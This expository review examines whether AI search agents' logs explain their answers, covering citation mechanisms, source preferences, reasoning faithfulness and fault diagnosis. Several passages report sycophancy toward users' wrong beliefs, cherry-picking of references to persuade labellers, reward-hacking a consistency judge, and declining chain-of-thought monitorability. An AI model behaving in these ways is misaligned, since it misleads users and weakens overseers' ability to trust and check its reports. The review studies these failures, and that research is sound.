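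Precision is low mainly because claims from memory are uncommon. Suppose 82 of 1,000 claims come from memory, close to the rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A detector with an AUROC of 0.78 might catch half of them, or 41, while wrongly flagging 14% of the other 918, or about 129. Only 24% of its warnings would be right. The warnings would be worthwhile only if a miss did more than about three times as much harm as a false alarm.

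The right value of c depends on the reader. A miss may hardly matter to someone looking up a film's release date, but it may matter far more than a false alarm to an engineer trying to correct a wrong answer.

### How one model decides to cite

All these methods measure what influenced the answer, but the model's decision to print a citation could depend on something else. *How Do LLMs Cite?*, by Ian van Dort and Maria Heuss, examines that decision inside Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", each with a one-sentence document, and told it to cite the document only if it was relevant. In one run the document contained the answer ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda"), and in the other it was a similar sentence about something else.

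The researchers used activation patching, which copies the output of one component from one run into the other. If the model then starts or stops citing, that component affects the decision. They measured the decision just after the answer, by comparing the scores for the opening bracket of a citation and for a full stop. The effect of a patch is:

effect = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

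Each term is the bracket's score minus the full stop's score. Suppose this difference is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. If patching a component in the irrelevant run raises the difference from −2 to 1, the effect is (1 + 2) ÷ (4 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch has restored half of the tendency to cite.

Many components contributed to the decision. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which move information between words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each word separately. The MLP in the earliest layer mattered at the word "Uganda" in the document, and its effect then appeared at "Uganda" in the question. The question was identical in both runs, but changing the model's internal representation of that one word could start or stop the citation. Heads and MLPs in layers 10 to 20 contributed next, and components in later layers shifted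 the model towards producing the bracket.

Disrupting a single attention head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite, but no single head restored more than about 30% of it. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that several conditions must hold before the model cites, and that it relies heavily on finding the same name in the question and the document. This reliance could explain why planted words can lead the model to cite the wrong passage.

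The experiment may make name-matching look more superficial than it is. The irrelevant documents were random sentences of the same form, so they generally lacked the name in the question. A careful reader would also start by checking whether the document was about Uganda. A more revealing test would use a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. If the model cited that document too, the name alone would be enough to produce a citation.

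The researchers also used their findings to repair citations. They restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers, by making the components that promote citing 20% stronger. They removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations by weakening the components that citing depends on. But when they strengthened the components across the whole question set, both correct and unwarranted citations became more common. The components therefore seem to control how readily the model cites more than whether its citations are correct.

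On harder questions that needed several documents, the same adjustment raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%, so nearly all the answers still failed the test.

Van Dort and Heuss suggest that citing may be a separate process that runs alongside answering, because they found that the model's representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences on the citation. But they acknowledge that they did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't tell how much the two processes overlap. On the harder questions, strengthening the citation components also raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%, which suggests some overlap. To show that the processes are separate, someone would need to identify the components that take the answer from the document, disable them, and see whether the model still cites the document.

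### Matching an answer to the training text

If a claim came from parametric memory, its origin is somewhere in the training text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches this text for the words of an answer. It works for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation that publishes its training data. The largest of these models was trained on 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents.

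The tool finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data, and keeps those made up of the least common words. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by similarity to the whole conversation. A sorted index lets it do this in about 4.5 seconds per answer, which is fast enough for ordinary use. If an answer says that the Space Needle in Seattle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the user can open a matching document and often find the address of the original web page. Users can't do this with a model whose developer keeps its training data private.

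Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the answer or evidence for it. A common fact may appear in thousands of documents, and the model might have learned it from others that word it differently. The model might also have assembled a familiar phrase from general patterns of language. Methods for estimating a training document's influence exist, but they require too much computation to use on trillions of tokens.

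The lack of a match also proves little, because a small change of wording is enough to prevent one. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on very short pieces, but on pieces longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source first much less often than another method did.

The pages a searching model retrieves may also be in its training data. If the model copied a sentence from a Wikipedia article in its context, the tool could find the same sentence in the training copy of that article. The match would not show whether the model had just read the sentence or had learned it in training.

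## Why the model chose these searches and these sources

The fourth premise is that a person can understand why the model searched as it did. The model decides whether to search, how to word its queries, which results to open, and which evidence to cite or leave out. Any of these decisions can determine the answer. Even if a record lists every query and page, and every citation is correct and faithful, it doesn't show why the model made those decisions.

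It can also be hard to tell why a model didn't search. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) cites a study by Sahil Kale in which four models searched for 87.5% to 93.9% of the questions that required it. For the rest, the record would show no searches, so a reader couldn't tell whether the model had trusted its parametric memory or had failed to notice that the question concerned something recent.

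### How a query can settle the answer

Suppose a user asks whether cherry juice helps people sleep, and that of the ten trials on the question, five found an improvement and five found none. One model searches for "cherry juice improves sleep study" and gets four trials that found an improvement and one that didn't. Another searches for "cherry juice sleep no effect" and gets one that did and four that didn't. Each model reads all five of its pages and summarises and cites them accurately. The first concludes that cherry juice probably works, and the second that it probably doesn't.

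A reader who sees the query about improvement knows that the model searched for evidence of a benefit. If the record is complete, they also know that it never searched for evidence against one, and they can run that search themselves. But they can't tell why the model chose those words or whether a neutral query would have changed the answer. The model may have copied the user's phrasing, relied on something it learned in training, or used words common in the titles of medical studies.

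Walters and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, that the date was 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over in March. The model searched for "site:paypal.com Alex Chriss CEO PayPal leadership", which restricted the results to PayPal's own site and included Chriss's name. It received 18 results, opened none of them and confirmed the false claim, citing an outdated article. Searching for a person's name is an obvious way to check a claim about them, although the query looks one-sided in hindsight.

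In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) measured how a user's mistaken belief affects each step of a search. They wrote small collections of very short documents about fictional people and events, so that models could not know the answers from training. The models could search by keyword and open documents, with a limit of eight actions. In one version, the user only asked a question, such as who wrote a certain book of tables. In another, the user also said they believed, wrongly, that it was Maren Corvane, and asked the model to check.

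The table shows how much the mistaken belief changed the results, in percentage points, over about 200 questions per model. "Contrary evidence" means a document that supports the correct answer.

| Model | Correct answers | Search returned contrary evidence | Model opened contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 | −55.5 | −55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −42.0 | −41.0 | −42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 | −9.5 | −32.5 |
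| MiniMax M2.5 | −21.5 | −0.5 | −7.0 |
| GLM-5 | −21.2 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −15.2 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.0 | 0.0 | +1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +2.0 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +2.0 | +2.0 | +0.5 |

The belief harmed different models at different steps. The two GPT models' searches often returned no contrary evidence. Qwen3-Next's searches usually returned it, but the model often didn't open it. MiniMax, GLM-5 and Haiku generally opened it but still gave more wrong answers. Xiao and Yu detected no effect on the other three Claude models.

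These figures come from queries and opened pages, so a detailed log can show where a search went wrong, but it is harder to establish why. Luna's queries tended to repeat the name the user had suggested, and the search tool ranked documents by matching words and returned at most three. Repeating the name could therefore have kept the contrary documents out of the results, even if the model had no preference for confirming the user's belief. Xiao and Yu could not separate these explanations, and they add that the models may have trusted the user or tended to agree with the user. A commercial search engine, which doesn't rely only on matching words, might well return more of the contrary evidence.

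Users' opinions commonly influence language models. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, 2026) tested 14 models on 42,000 factual questions and found this influence in all of them. How confidently the user stated the opinion was among the most important factors.

### Which results the model opens

Models differ greatly in how often they open the pages a search returns. Walters and colleagues asked seven model configurations about facts that had changed since the models' training, and gave each the same ten search results per question. The share of searches in which the model opened no page ranged from 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b to 76.0% for Qwen3-8B. Answers based only on the extracts in the results were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. A record that lists opened pages would show when a model had opened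 none, but not whether it had any grounds for treating the extracts as enough.

The order of the results can also matter more than their content. Xiao and Yu gave ten models a page of three results, one supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one irrelevant. The models had three actions, enough to search once and open both relevant documents. When the document with the wrong answer came first instead of second, nine of the ten models were more likely to give that answer, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. The result for the tenth, Claude Fable 5, was unclear because some responses were missing. When the models received all the evidence in full without having to search, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten.

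When the wrong document was listed first, Claude Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in none of the 58 runs in which it opened the right document, and in 43% of the 142 runs in which it didn't. Swapping two lines in the list might have changed the model's choice in one of those runs, but a person looking at the run might suppose that the model had judged one source more reliable.

Earlier searches also influence later ones. In another experiment, Xiao and Yu started some runs with a ready-made history of ten unproductive searches. Qwen3-Next switched to a more productive line of search in every run without a history, in 87% of runs after ten unrelated searches, and in only 23.5% after ten searches along the unproductive line. Seven other models showed smaller effects, of 3.6 to 17.4 points.

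In a separate comparison, it made no detectable difference whether the researchers described the earlier searches as the model's own or as another assistant's, so reluctance to abandon one's own work probably doesn't explain this behavior. Labels from human psychology can therefore suggest the wrong cause. *Lost in the Maze* (2025), for example, counts a search as showing confirmation bias if the model spends at least half of its actions pursuing the same wrong answer. Anyone who knew the right answer could find this pattern in a log, but many causes could produce it.

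A model also chooses when to stop reading. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests research agents by adding one plausible document that directly states a conflicting answer, while keeping the accurate records available. The agents did not consistently go on to check those records. Their logs would show that they stopped, but someone would have to rerun the search without the added document to find out whether it was the reason.

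### Preferences for particular sources

Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested whether models favour some websites even when others offer something equally good. They gave 12 models 4,822 requests for products, hotels or academic papers. They compared items that met the same requirements, and rotated each list so that every item appeared in every position. Because sources faced different competitors, the researchers estimated a rating β for each source and converted it into a preference score:

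score = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1 + ν·e^(β/2))

The parameter ν accounts for ties. The average source has a β of 0 and therefore a score of 0. A score of 0.10 means the model would choose items from that source 10 percentage points more often than items from the average source.

Every model favoured some sources and avoided others in all three areas. For instance, ten of the 12 models preferred Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia. These preferences could outweigh quality. The researchers looked at pairs in which one item was worse, meaning it met one requirement fewer than the other, and the model chose only one of the two. If the worse item came from a preferred source and the better one from a source the model avoided, the model chose the worse item 68% of the time (the median across models and areas). With the sources reversed, it did so 2% of the time.

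A preferred source's items might still have been better in ways the requirements missed. To rule this out, Song and colleagues swapped the source labels and left the titles and descriptions unchanged. Items did better under the preferred label for every model in every area, by 2.5 to 64.7 points, although three of the 36 differences were not statistically significant.

They also showed how such a preference can arise. They trained three small models to choose the better of two products from invented shops, with one shop's name on the better product 80% of the time. After training, the models chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time even when the products were equally good. When the shop's name had been on the better product only half the time in training, they chose it about half the time. In a case like this, the model's training data explains its choice, and the search record doesn't include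 that data.

The experiments concern recommendations, so the same preferences may not apply when a model looks for evidence for a claim. AI search engines select sources differently from traditional ones. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) compared six AI search engines with two traditional ones on 55,936 questions, and 37% of the domains the AI engines returned were missing from the traditional results. The AI engines tended to favour pages with more readable text and more outgoing links. But this is a correlation across whole systems, so the search software may have selected the pages rather than the model.

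### Training on approval, and what answers leave out

A model may also learn to choose sources because people find them persuasive. Nakano and colleagues raised this possibility for WebGPT, which learned from labellers' comparisons of answers. The labellers judged whether reliable references backed the claims, but did not have to do their own research, so they could prefer a one-sided answer with convincing extracts and not know what it had left out. In the cherry juice example, labellers might well prefer an answer that cites four favourable trials to one that describes all ten as inconclusive.

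Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure encourages models to "cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing", and that more capable models would probably make the problem worse. In its announcement of the system, OpenAI concluded that citations would eventually not be enough for people to evaluate a model's accuracy.

The researchers noted that WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions in a question, which was an early sign of the problem. They tested this with conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, writing a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming question about each. The neutral question about the moon landing was when it happened, and the affirming one was why the government had faked it. Affirming questions seemed to produce inaccurate answers more often, but the sample was too small to be sure. They found no clear effect on whether the answers endorsed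 the false belief. All three sizes of the model rejected such beliefs more often than they endorsed them, and larger models did so more.

This is weak evidence for the warning because the experiment did not include a model that had learned without human approval, so it can't show that approval was the cause. The models also made assumptions when the question had no stance. When the researchers asked one version 64 times what a wedding looks like, 20 answers mentioned America or Americans, and only four focused on another named culture.

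More recent evidence supports part of the mechanism. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed about 12,000 votes on answers from models that search. The number of citations influenced people's preferences, even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims. Training a model on such votes could therefore reward it for the number of its citations rather than their content.

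One-sided answers were also common in the audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, which included 168 questions on debated issues. They counted an answer as one-sided if it had no statements for one of the two sides. Among the deep research agents, the rate ranged from 54.7% for GPT-5 to 94.8% for Copilot Think Deeper. These rates are high, since a single opposing statement was enough to avoid the label. But some questions asked for only one side, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" The audit also scored finished answers, so it can't show whether the search results lacked opposing evidence or the models found it and left it out.

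*Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) treats the pages an agent reads as a biased sample and tries to correct for the bias. As a simplified example, suppose a model has an 80% chance of opening each of the five favourable trials and a 20% chance of opening each of the five unfavourable ones. On average it reads four favourable trials and one unfavourable one. Dividing each count by the probability of opening that kind of trial gives 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 and 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5, which restores the true balance. The paper's method also predicts which side each available document supports. It reduced the error in estimating the overall balance by 9.2% on questions from systematic reviews, and by as much as 60.1% for a public research agent. But the method needs the probability that the agent would select each document, which the providers' search records don't include.

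Nakano and colleagues suggested debate as a remedy but did not test it. Developers would train models to find evidence for and against a claim, so a model arguing against cherry juice would have an incentive to find the trials that the other model had ignored. The person judging the debate would then see this evidence without having to know that it existed. Debate could still fail if both models learned to choose whatever persuades the judge. And although it could limit the harm from a biased selection of evidence, it wouldn't explain why the model made that selection.

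An easier remedy is to tell a model to look for evidence against its leading answer. When Xiao and Yu did this in the runs where the user was mistaken, accuracy rose by 23 points for Qwen3-Next and 30.1 for GLM-5. MiniMax opened contrary evidence more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. So a record with searches on both sides doesn't guarantee that the model weighed the evidence well.

### Whether written reasoning fills the gap

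Many models write out some reasoning before they search, which might seem to supply the missing explanation. Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, checked how well this reasoning matches what search agents do. They asked whether each query followed from the reasoning before it, whether the reasoning after a search used the retrieved text, and whether the final answer appeared in the last piece of reasoning. A language model judged the first two, and a simple text comparison settled the third. These are the results for three agents with about 7 billion parameters each, on questions that require facts from several pages:

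| | Search-R1 | ReSearch | DeSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query follows from the reasoning | 81.7% | 80.8% | 25.6% |
| Reasoning uses the retrieved text | 56.4% | 58.6% | 16.0% |
| Answer appears in the reasoning | 77.4% | 91.2% | 48.5% |
| Correct answers | 43.3% | 40.6% | 42.4% |

DeSA answered about as many questions correctly as the others, although its reasoning matched its behaviour far less often. Correct answers therefore don't indicate that the written reasoning describes the search. Xu and colleagues concluded that queries generally matched the reasoning well and that the use of retrieved text was the weak point. That is true of Search-R1 and ReSearch, but DeSA's queries usually didn't match its reasoning on these questions.

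The researchers then developed VERITAS, a training method that rewards consistency as well as correct answers. In its most accurate version, the reward was:

reward = correct answer + 0.05 × reasoning uses the retrieved text

Across seven sets of questions, this extra reward raised Search-R1's score for using retrieved text from 60.8% to 69.7%, and its share of correct answers from 43.1% to 44.7%. The match between reasoning and queries, which the researchers did not reward, barely changed. They introduced the extra reward only after the first pass through the training data. When they applied it from the start, the score for using retrieved text rose further, to 76.6%, but only 43.3% of answers were correct. They think the model had learned to satisfy the judge at the expense of answering correctly.

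These scores measure whether the texts agree, but agreement doesn't show that the reasoning caused the search. A stricter test would change the reasoning and check whether the query changes too. Agreement is also weak evidence that the citations are correct because, as Khan and Bhuyan point out, an agent can describe its search honestly and still credit the wrong passage.

Even reasoning that did cause the query may explain very little. If a model writes that it needs studies showing that cherry juice improves sleep, and then searches for them, the query matches the reasoning, but the reasoning doesn't explain why the model looked only for studies that showed an improvement.

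Experiments can test some of the reasons that models give. Song and colleagues noticed that when a product's description lacked a price, models sometimes justified choosing a preferred shop by writing that it usually had low prices. They then added the same acceptable price to both products. If the stated reason fully explained the preference, the preference should have disappeared. For Tulu-3-8B, the preferred shop's share of choices fell from 87.6% to 59.3%, so the assumption about prices probably explained much of the preference. For Qwen3.5-27B, it fell only from 96.4% to 93.6%, so something else must have mattered more.

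Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that the ability to reason without writing the steps down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. A model with this ability could compare sources and reject some without mentioning it.

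### What a query is evidence of

Queries are stronger evidence than a model's account of itself, because the search engine ran them and they helped determine which pages came back. A model can give a reason that had no effect on its choice. If it writes that it looked for evidence on both sides, but a complete record contains only searches for benefits, the reader should trust the record.

A query is therefore good evidence of what the model searched for, when it searched, and what was already in its context then. A complete set of queries also shows what the model never searched for. Neither establishes why the model chose a query, since the user's wording, a claim learned in training or a habit of phrasing could all produce the same one.

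Repeating a question with different wording can narrow down why a model chose its searches. Someone could ask about cherry juice neutrally, then say they believe it works, then say they believe it doesn't, running each version many times because a model's queries vary. If the queries follow the stated belief, the user's wording influenced the search. If the model looks for benefits in all three versions, its training or instructions are the more likely cause. Xiao and Yu's experiments work similarly. They show what changes a model's choice, but not how the model arrives at it internally.

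## Finding the faulty step in a wrong answer

The argument for transparency is that it lets a person find and fix the faults in an answer. Someone can test this without fully explaining the model's choices, by finding the step that caused a wrong answer, changing it, and checking whether the new result is the expected one. The search record helps narrow down the possible causes, but it usually leaves several, and choosing between them takes experiments.

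### Nine faults and how to test for them

The table lists nine faults, roughly in the order in which they can occur, with a test that can confirm each one.

| Fault | What the record shows | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No search | No queries | Require a search |
| Poor query | A query with, say, a wrong name or an old date | Run a better query and look for the right page |
| Right page not found | A sensible query, but no sign of the page | Rerun the query, then supply the page |
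| Page found but not opened | The page among the results, with no entry for opening it | Supply the full page |
| Passage lost before the context | The right page, often cited | Supply the passage and see whether the error disappears |
| Passage misread | The right page, often cited | Hold the passages fixed and edit the detail the model seems to have picked up; the wrong answer should change too |
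| Memory overriding the passage | The right page, often cited | Remove the context; the same wrong answer should return |
| Wrong citation | A cited page that doesn't support the claim | Hold the passages fixed and look for one that does |
| Bad source | A cited page that supports a false claim | Replace it with a known good page |

When a model finds the right page but gives the wrong answer, the record may not show whether it lost the passage, misread it or made an error from memory. Some recent benchmarks separate faults of this kind. *SGR-Bench* (2026) has a category for agents that reach the right page but misread a value on it. *EpiBench* (2026), which tests work with scientific papers, adds the failure to reuse evidence the agent has already read, which matters in long conversations.

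Each test also needs a control run with nothing changed, like the one Khan and Bhuyan included when they planted phrases in passages. A model may give a different answer the second time even if its input is the same, so one successful retry is little evidence that the change fixed the error.

### One wrong answer, step by step

Suppose a user asks when the Northgate, an invented museum, closes on Sundays. The model answers 6 pm and cites the museum's visitor page, but the museum has closed at 4 pm on Sundays since March. The search record contains one sensible query and five results, with the museum's page at the top. Anyone who opens the page will find a timetable with the correct closing time, and will probably conclude that the model misread it.

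The app's developer first asks the same question 20 times without changing anything. The model gives the wrong answer, 6 pm, in 14 runs and the right answer, 4 pm, in six. If the developer had changed a setting and tried once, the model would have had about a 30% chance of answering correctly even if the change did nothing.

Next, the developer runs the query separately. The museum's page comes first every time, so the query and the search engine probably aren't causing the error. The developer then turns off search and puts the full page in the context. Now 19 of 20 answers are right, which suggests that the model isn't misreading the page or overriding it from memory. To check that the model is using the timetable, the developer changes the Sunday hour to 5 pm, and 18 of 20 answers change to match.

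When the developer removes the page as well, the model answers 6 pm in 17 of 20 runs, presumably because it learned the old hours in training. So the wrong hour does come from parametric memory, but the model uses it only when it has no timetable. The most likely explanation is that the search tool delivered only the top of the page. The developer can't read what the tool delivered, but can imitate it by supplying only the opening paragraphs. The model then answers 6 pm in 15 of 20 runs, close to the original 14.

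The developer therefore raises the limit on how much text the tool returns, and predicts that the model will do about as well as it did with the full page. The model gets 18 of 20 right, so the system was debuggable for this error. Switching to a model that reads more carefully would have helped little, because the timetable was usually missing from the context.

### Sorting a hundred errors

Suppose the developer collects 100 errors, including true statements with the wrong citation, and sorts them first by reading the records and then by running the tests.

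| Fault | From the record | After the tests | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 8 | 8 | Require a search for facts that change |
| Poor query | 14 | 9 | Have the model try several wordings |
| Right page not found | 16 | 21 | Use a better search engine |
| Page found but not opened | 12 | 7 | Have the model open pages before citing them |
| Passage lost | 0 | 16 | Deliver more of each page |
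| Passage misread | 34 | 12 | Use a model that reads more accurately |
| Memory overriding the passage | 0 | 11 | Have the model report conflicts with the page |
| Wrong citation | 6 | 6 | Check citations after writing |
| Bad source | 10 | 10 | Block the source |

According to the tests, 13 of the 34 errors that look like misreading in the record came from lost passages and nine from the model's memory. From the record alone, misreading would seem by far the biggest problem. In five of the 14 cases with a poor query, a better query didn't find the page either. In five of the 12 cases with an unopened page, opening it made no difference, because the tool cut out the passage (three cases) or the model still answered from memory (two).

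Suppose each repair fixes half of the errors at its own step, and the developer can afford only one. A developer who relied on the record would pay for a more accurate model, expecting to fix 17 errors but fixing only six. Choosing a better search engine, based on the tests, would fix ten or 11. Giving the model more of each page might be better value still, since it may only require changing a setting, but the developer would find no reason in the record to try it.

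Running five tests 20 times each on 100 errors takes 10,000 runs, so a developer might well test only a sample of the errors from each group.

### Whether the evidence was there

A simpler division is based only on whether the context contained enough information to answer the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient if it supports a plausible and definite answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the context adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the right answer. A context with a false answer can therefore count as sufficient, so the label can't be used to detect a bad source.

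Joren and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to sort several models' answers by whether the context was sufficient to answer the question. They relied on it because it agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. The models made some errors even with sufficient context, which better searching alone would not have prevented. With insufficient context, the leading models of the time still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly, often from memory or by a lucky guess, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the search worked.

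Their results also suggest that removing the context might not reveal a belief that influenced the model's original answer, because the model might decline to answer without the documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without documents, but only 52% with them.

Joren and colleagues then used the sufficiency label, together with the model's own confidence, to decide when a model should decline. Among the questions the models still answered, the share of correct answers rose by 2% to 10%. Declining prevents some wrong answers but doesn't correct them.

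To find out how much each step contributes, researchers need to change one part of a system and keep the rest the same. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built *BrowseComp-Plus* for this purpose. They started from BrowseComp, a set of very hard questions that require long searches, and kept 830 for which people could verify the supporting documents. They combined these documents with misleading ones in a fixed collection of 100,195 web pages. This allowed them to run the same model, GPT-4.1, with different search tools:

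| What GPT-4.1 had | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Search by matching words | 14.6% |
| Search by similarity of meaning | 35.4% |
| Search by similarity of meaning, and a tool for opening full documents | 43.6% |
| All the supporting documents, without searching | 93.5% |

Replacing the search engine added about 21 percentage points. Letting the model open documents added eight more, because the search tool returned only the first 512 tokens of each one. For 13.5% of the questions, the answer appeared only after that point in the documents. Human annotators confirmed that the documents were also enough to answer the last 6.5% of questions, so the remaining errors came from how the model read the documents or reasoned about them.

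The search engine explains at most part of the gap between 43.6% and 93.5%, because supplying the right documents also spares the model from writing queries, rejecting misleading pages and deciding when to stop. The open model Qwen3-32B answered 83.3% of questions correctly when given the documents, but only 10.4% when it had to find them with a search engine that matches text by meaning. It ran fewer than one search per question on average, although its instructions told it to use the tool, so a better search engine could do little to improve its answers.

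These models are old now, but researchers still use the collection. *CORE* (2026), for instance, tests a new search method on all 830 questions.

### Repairs that move the fault

A repair at one step can cause errors at another, so it helps to score the steps separately. Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024) developed *RAGChecker*, which breaks answers into claims and scores searching and writing separately. Suppose a complete answer would contain ten claims, the retrieved passages support eight of them, and the model's answer includes five of those eight. The search missed two claims, so claim recall, the score for the search, is 8 ÷ 10 = 80%. The model left out three of the eight supported claims, so context utilisation, the score for using what the search found, is 5 ÷ 8 = 62.5%.

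A third score, noise sensitivity, is the share of the answer's claims that are wrong but supported by a retrieved passage. Ru and colleagues tested eight systems on 4,162 questions and then changed some common settings. Retrieving 20 passages instead of five gave the models more of the right material, and claim recall rose from 61.5% to 77.6%. But it also gave them more misleading material, and noise sensitivity rose from 34.0% to 35.4%. The overall score, which combines accuracy and completeness, rose only from 51.7 to 53.4.

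The researchers also instructed the models to use the passages fully and ignore noise. Context utilisation rose from 59.2% to 63.7%, but noise sensitivity rose too, from 35.4% to 38.1%. A developer who tracked only context utilisation would have missed the new errors.

RAGChecker is less informative about when a model answers from memory, because it counts a correct claim as the model's own knowledge only if no retrieved passage supports it. If a model answers "Berlin" from memory and a retrieved passage supports that answer, RAGChecker attributes the answer to the passage.

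### Where long investigations go wrong

A research agent may run dozens of searches, and an early mistake can affect everything that follows. For *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,243 failed runs from eight open models. The runs averaged 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens each. For each run, an annotator marked the earliest decision that established the failure and recorded its cause and a suitable repair.

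Only 22.8% of the runs failed mainly because the agent never looked for or inspected the key evidence. The most common fault, at 27.2%, was mishandling possible answers, for example by settling on one too early or dropping one that was still viable. In another 19.1%, the agent accepted an answer that broke one of the question's conditions. In a quarter of all failures, the correct answer appeared word for word in text the agent had already retrieved.

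Agents that searched more had fewer failures from missing evidence but more trouble keeping track of candidates and conditions. The correlation was strong (−0.88), but it was based on only eight agents.

*Explore Before Committing* (2026) attributes about 78% of failures on BrowseComp to the early choice of a search direction, which seems very different from what Liang and colleagues found. On GAIA, a set of more varied tasks for AI assistants, the figure was about 6%. Liang and colleagues took their questions from BrowseComp and four other sets, so the mix of questions may explain part of the difference. The definitions probably matter too, because an agent that commits too early to a wrong answer could count as choosing a bad direction in one study and as mishandling candidates in the other. Developers would therefore do better to sort their own system's errors than to rely on published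 percentages.

Liang and colleagues also kept only failures that annotators could explain from the log, and used only models that show their reasoning. Their percentages may therefore understate how common faults are that don't appear in the log, such as the software removing a passage.

An error in a log may not be the cause of a wrong answer. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, studied 2,790 runs by agents built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They marked only errors that affected the path to the answer, not failed searches or guesses that the agent later dropped. Even so, 36.9% of the successful runs contained at least one marked error. Retrieval steps were common but had a relatively low error rate. The rate was much higher in steps where agents made decisions or wrote the final answer.

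### Having a model find the fault

Reading such logs by hand takes a long time, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) defines the target as the earliest step that introduces the error responsible for the failure, and notes that labelling it requires costly experts. Human-labelled test sets are therefore small. *CatchBench* (2026) lists one with 184 logs and another with 148 logs that contain 841 errors. It also lists a set of 12,326 runs in which researchers inserted the errors themselves, so they know exactly where each one is, although inserted errors may not resemble natural ones.

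Liang and colleagues' system has a language model read each log in three ways: as a whole, backwards from any condition the evidence doesn't support, and forwards from the start. The same model then compares the three reports with the log and chooses a step and a cause for the error. It is told that the answer is wrong, but it isn't given the right answer and can't search.

With GPT-5.5, the system found the exact faulty step in 44.9% of runs, compared with 39.0% for the best simpler method. It chose a step within the range annotators considered acceptable in 58.7% of runs, and got both the range and the cause right in 38.1%. These diagnoses can help a developer decide where to look first, but most of them were wrong about the step or the cause.

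Scores like these can also be misleading. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that on one set of retail tasks, always naming the last step as the faulty one was right 96% of the time. Many of those failures were omissions, which annotators had marked at the point where the agent gave up. A method could therefore score well without reading the log. Scores on search logs also need to be compared with guesses based only on a step's position, since 45.9% of the decisive errors that Liang and colleagues marked came in the final third of the run.

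A more capable model may not be better at finding the faulty step. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports that using GPT-5.1 did not consistently improve fault location, and that some logs contain several plausible failure points. When two steps both look responsible, someone has to correct one and see whether the answer changes, because rereading the log won't show which is at fault.

### Whether a diagnosis leads to a repair

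Liang and colleagues tried this on a separate set of 335 questions about recent facts. They took the wrong answers of two agents, 213 from Kimi-K2.6 and 300 from the smaller Quest-35B. For each, they kept the log up to the step their system had identified as faulty, added an instruction on how to proceed, and let the agent continue. The table shows how many of the wrong answers became right.

| What the agent did | Kimi-K2.6 | Quest-35B |
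|---|---|---|
| Started again without guidance | 9.4% | 5.0% |
| Continued from the blamed step with a general hint to reconsider | 5.6% | 4.7% |
| Continued from the blamed step with a specific repair | 17.4% | 10.3% |

The specific repair worked about twice as often as starting again, which is good evidence that the diagnoses were informative. The general hint did no better than starting again, so knowing where the faulty step was wasn't enough on its own. The researchers suggest that an agent that continues from an old log also keeps the reasoning that led to its mistake.

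However, more than four in five wrong answers stayed wrong after the repairs. The researchers also tried the repairs only on answers they already knew were wrong. In ordinary use, a developer often doesn't know which answers are wrong, and the repair instructions might make some right answers wrong.

*Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) matches four types of error to four repairs. If the answer is right but in the wrong form, the system rewrites it. If the evidence is sufficient, it reasons again from the same passages. If a good query fails, it rewords the query and retrieves more. If the query itself is misguided, it plans a new search. With the small model Qwen3-8B, this fixed 19.8% to 22.5% of failures across three kinds of agent, compared with 9.8% to 16.6% for starting again, and it took less time.

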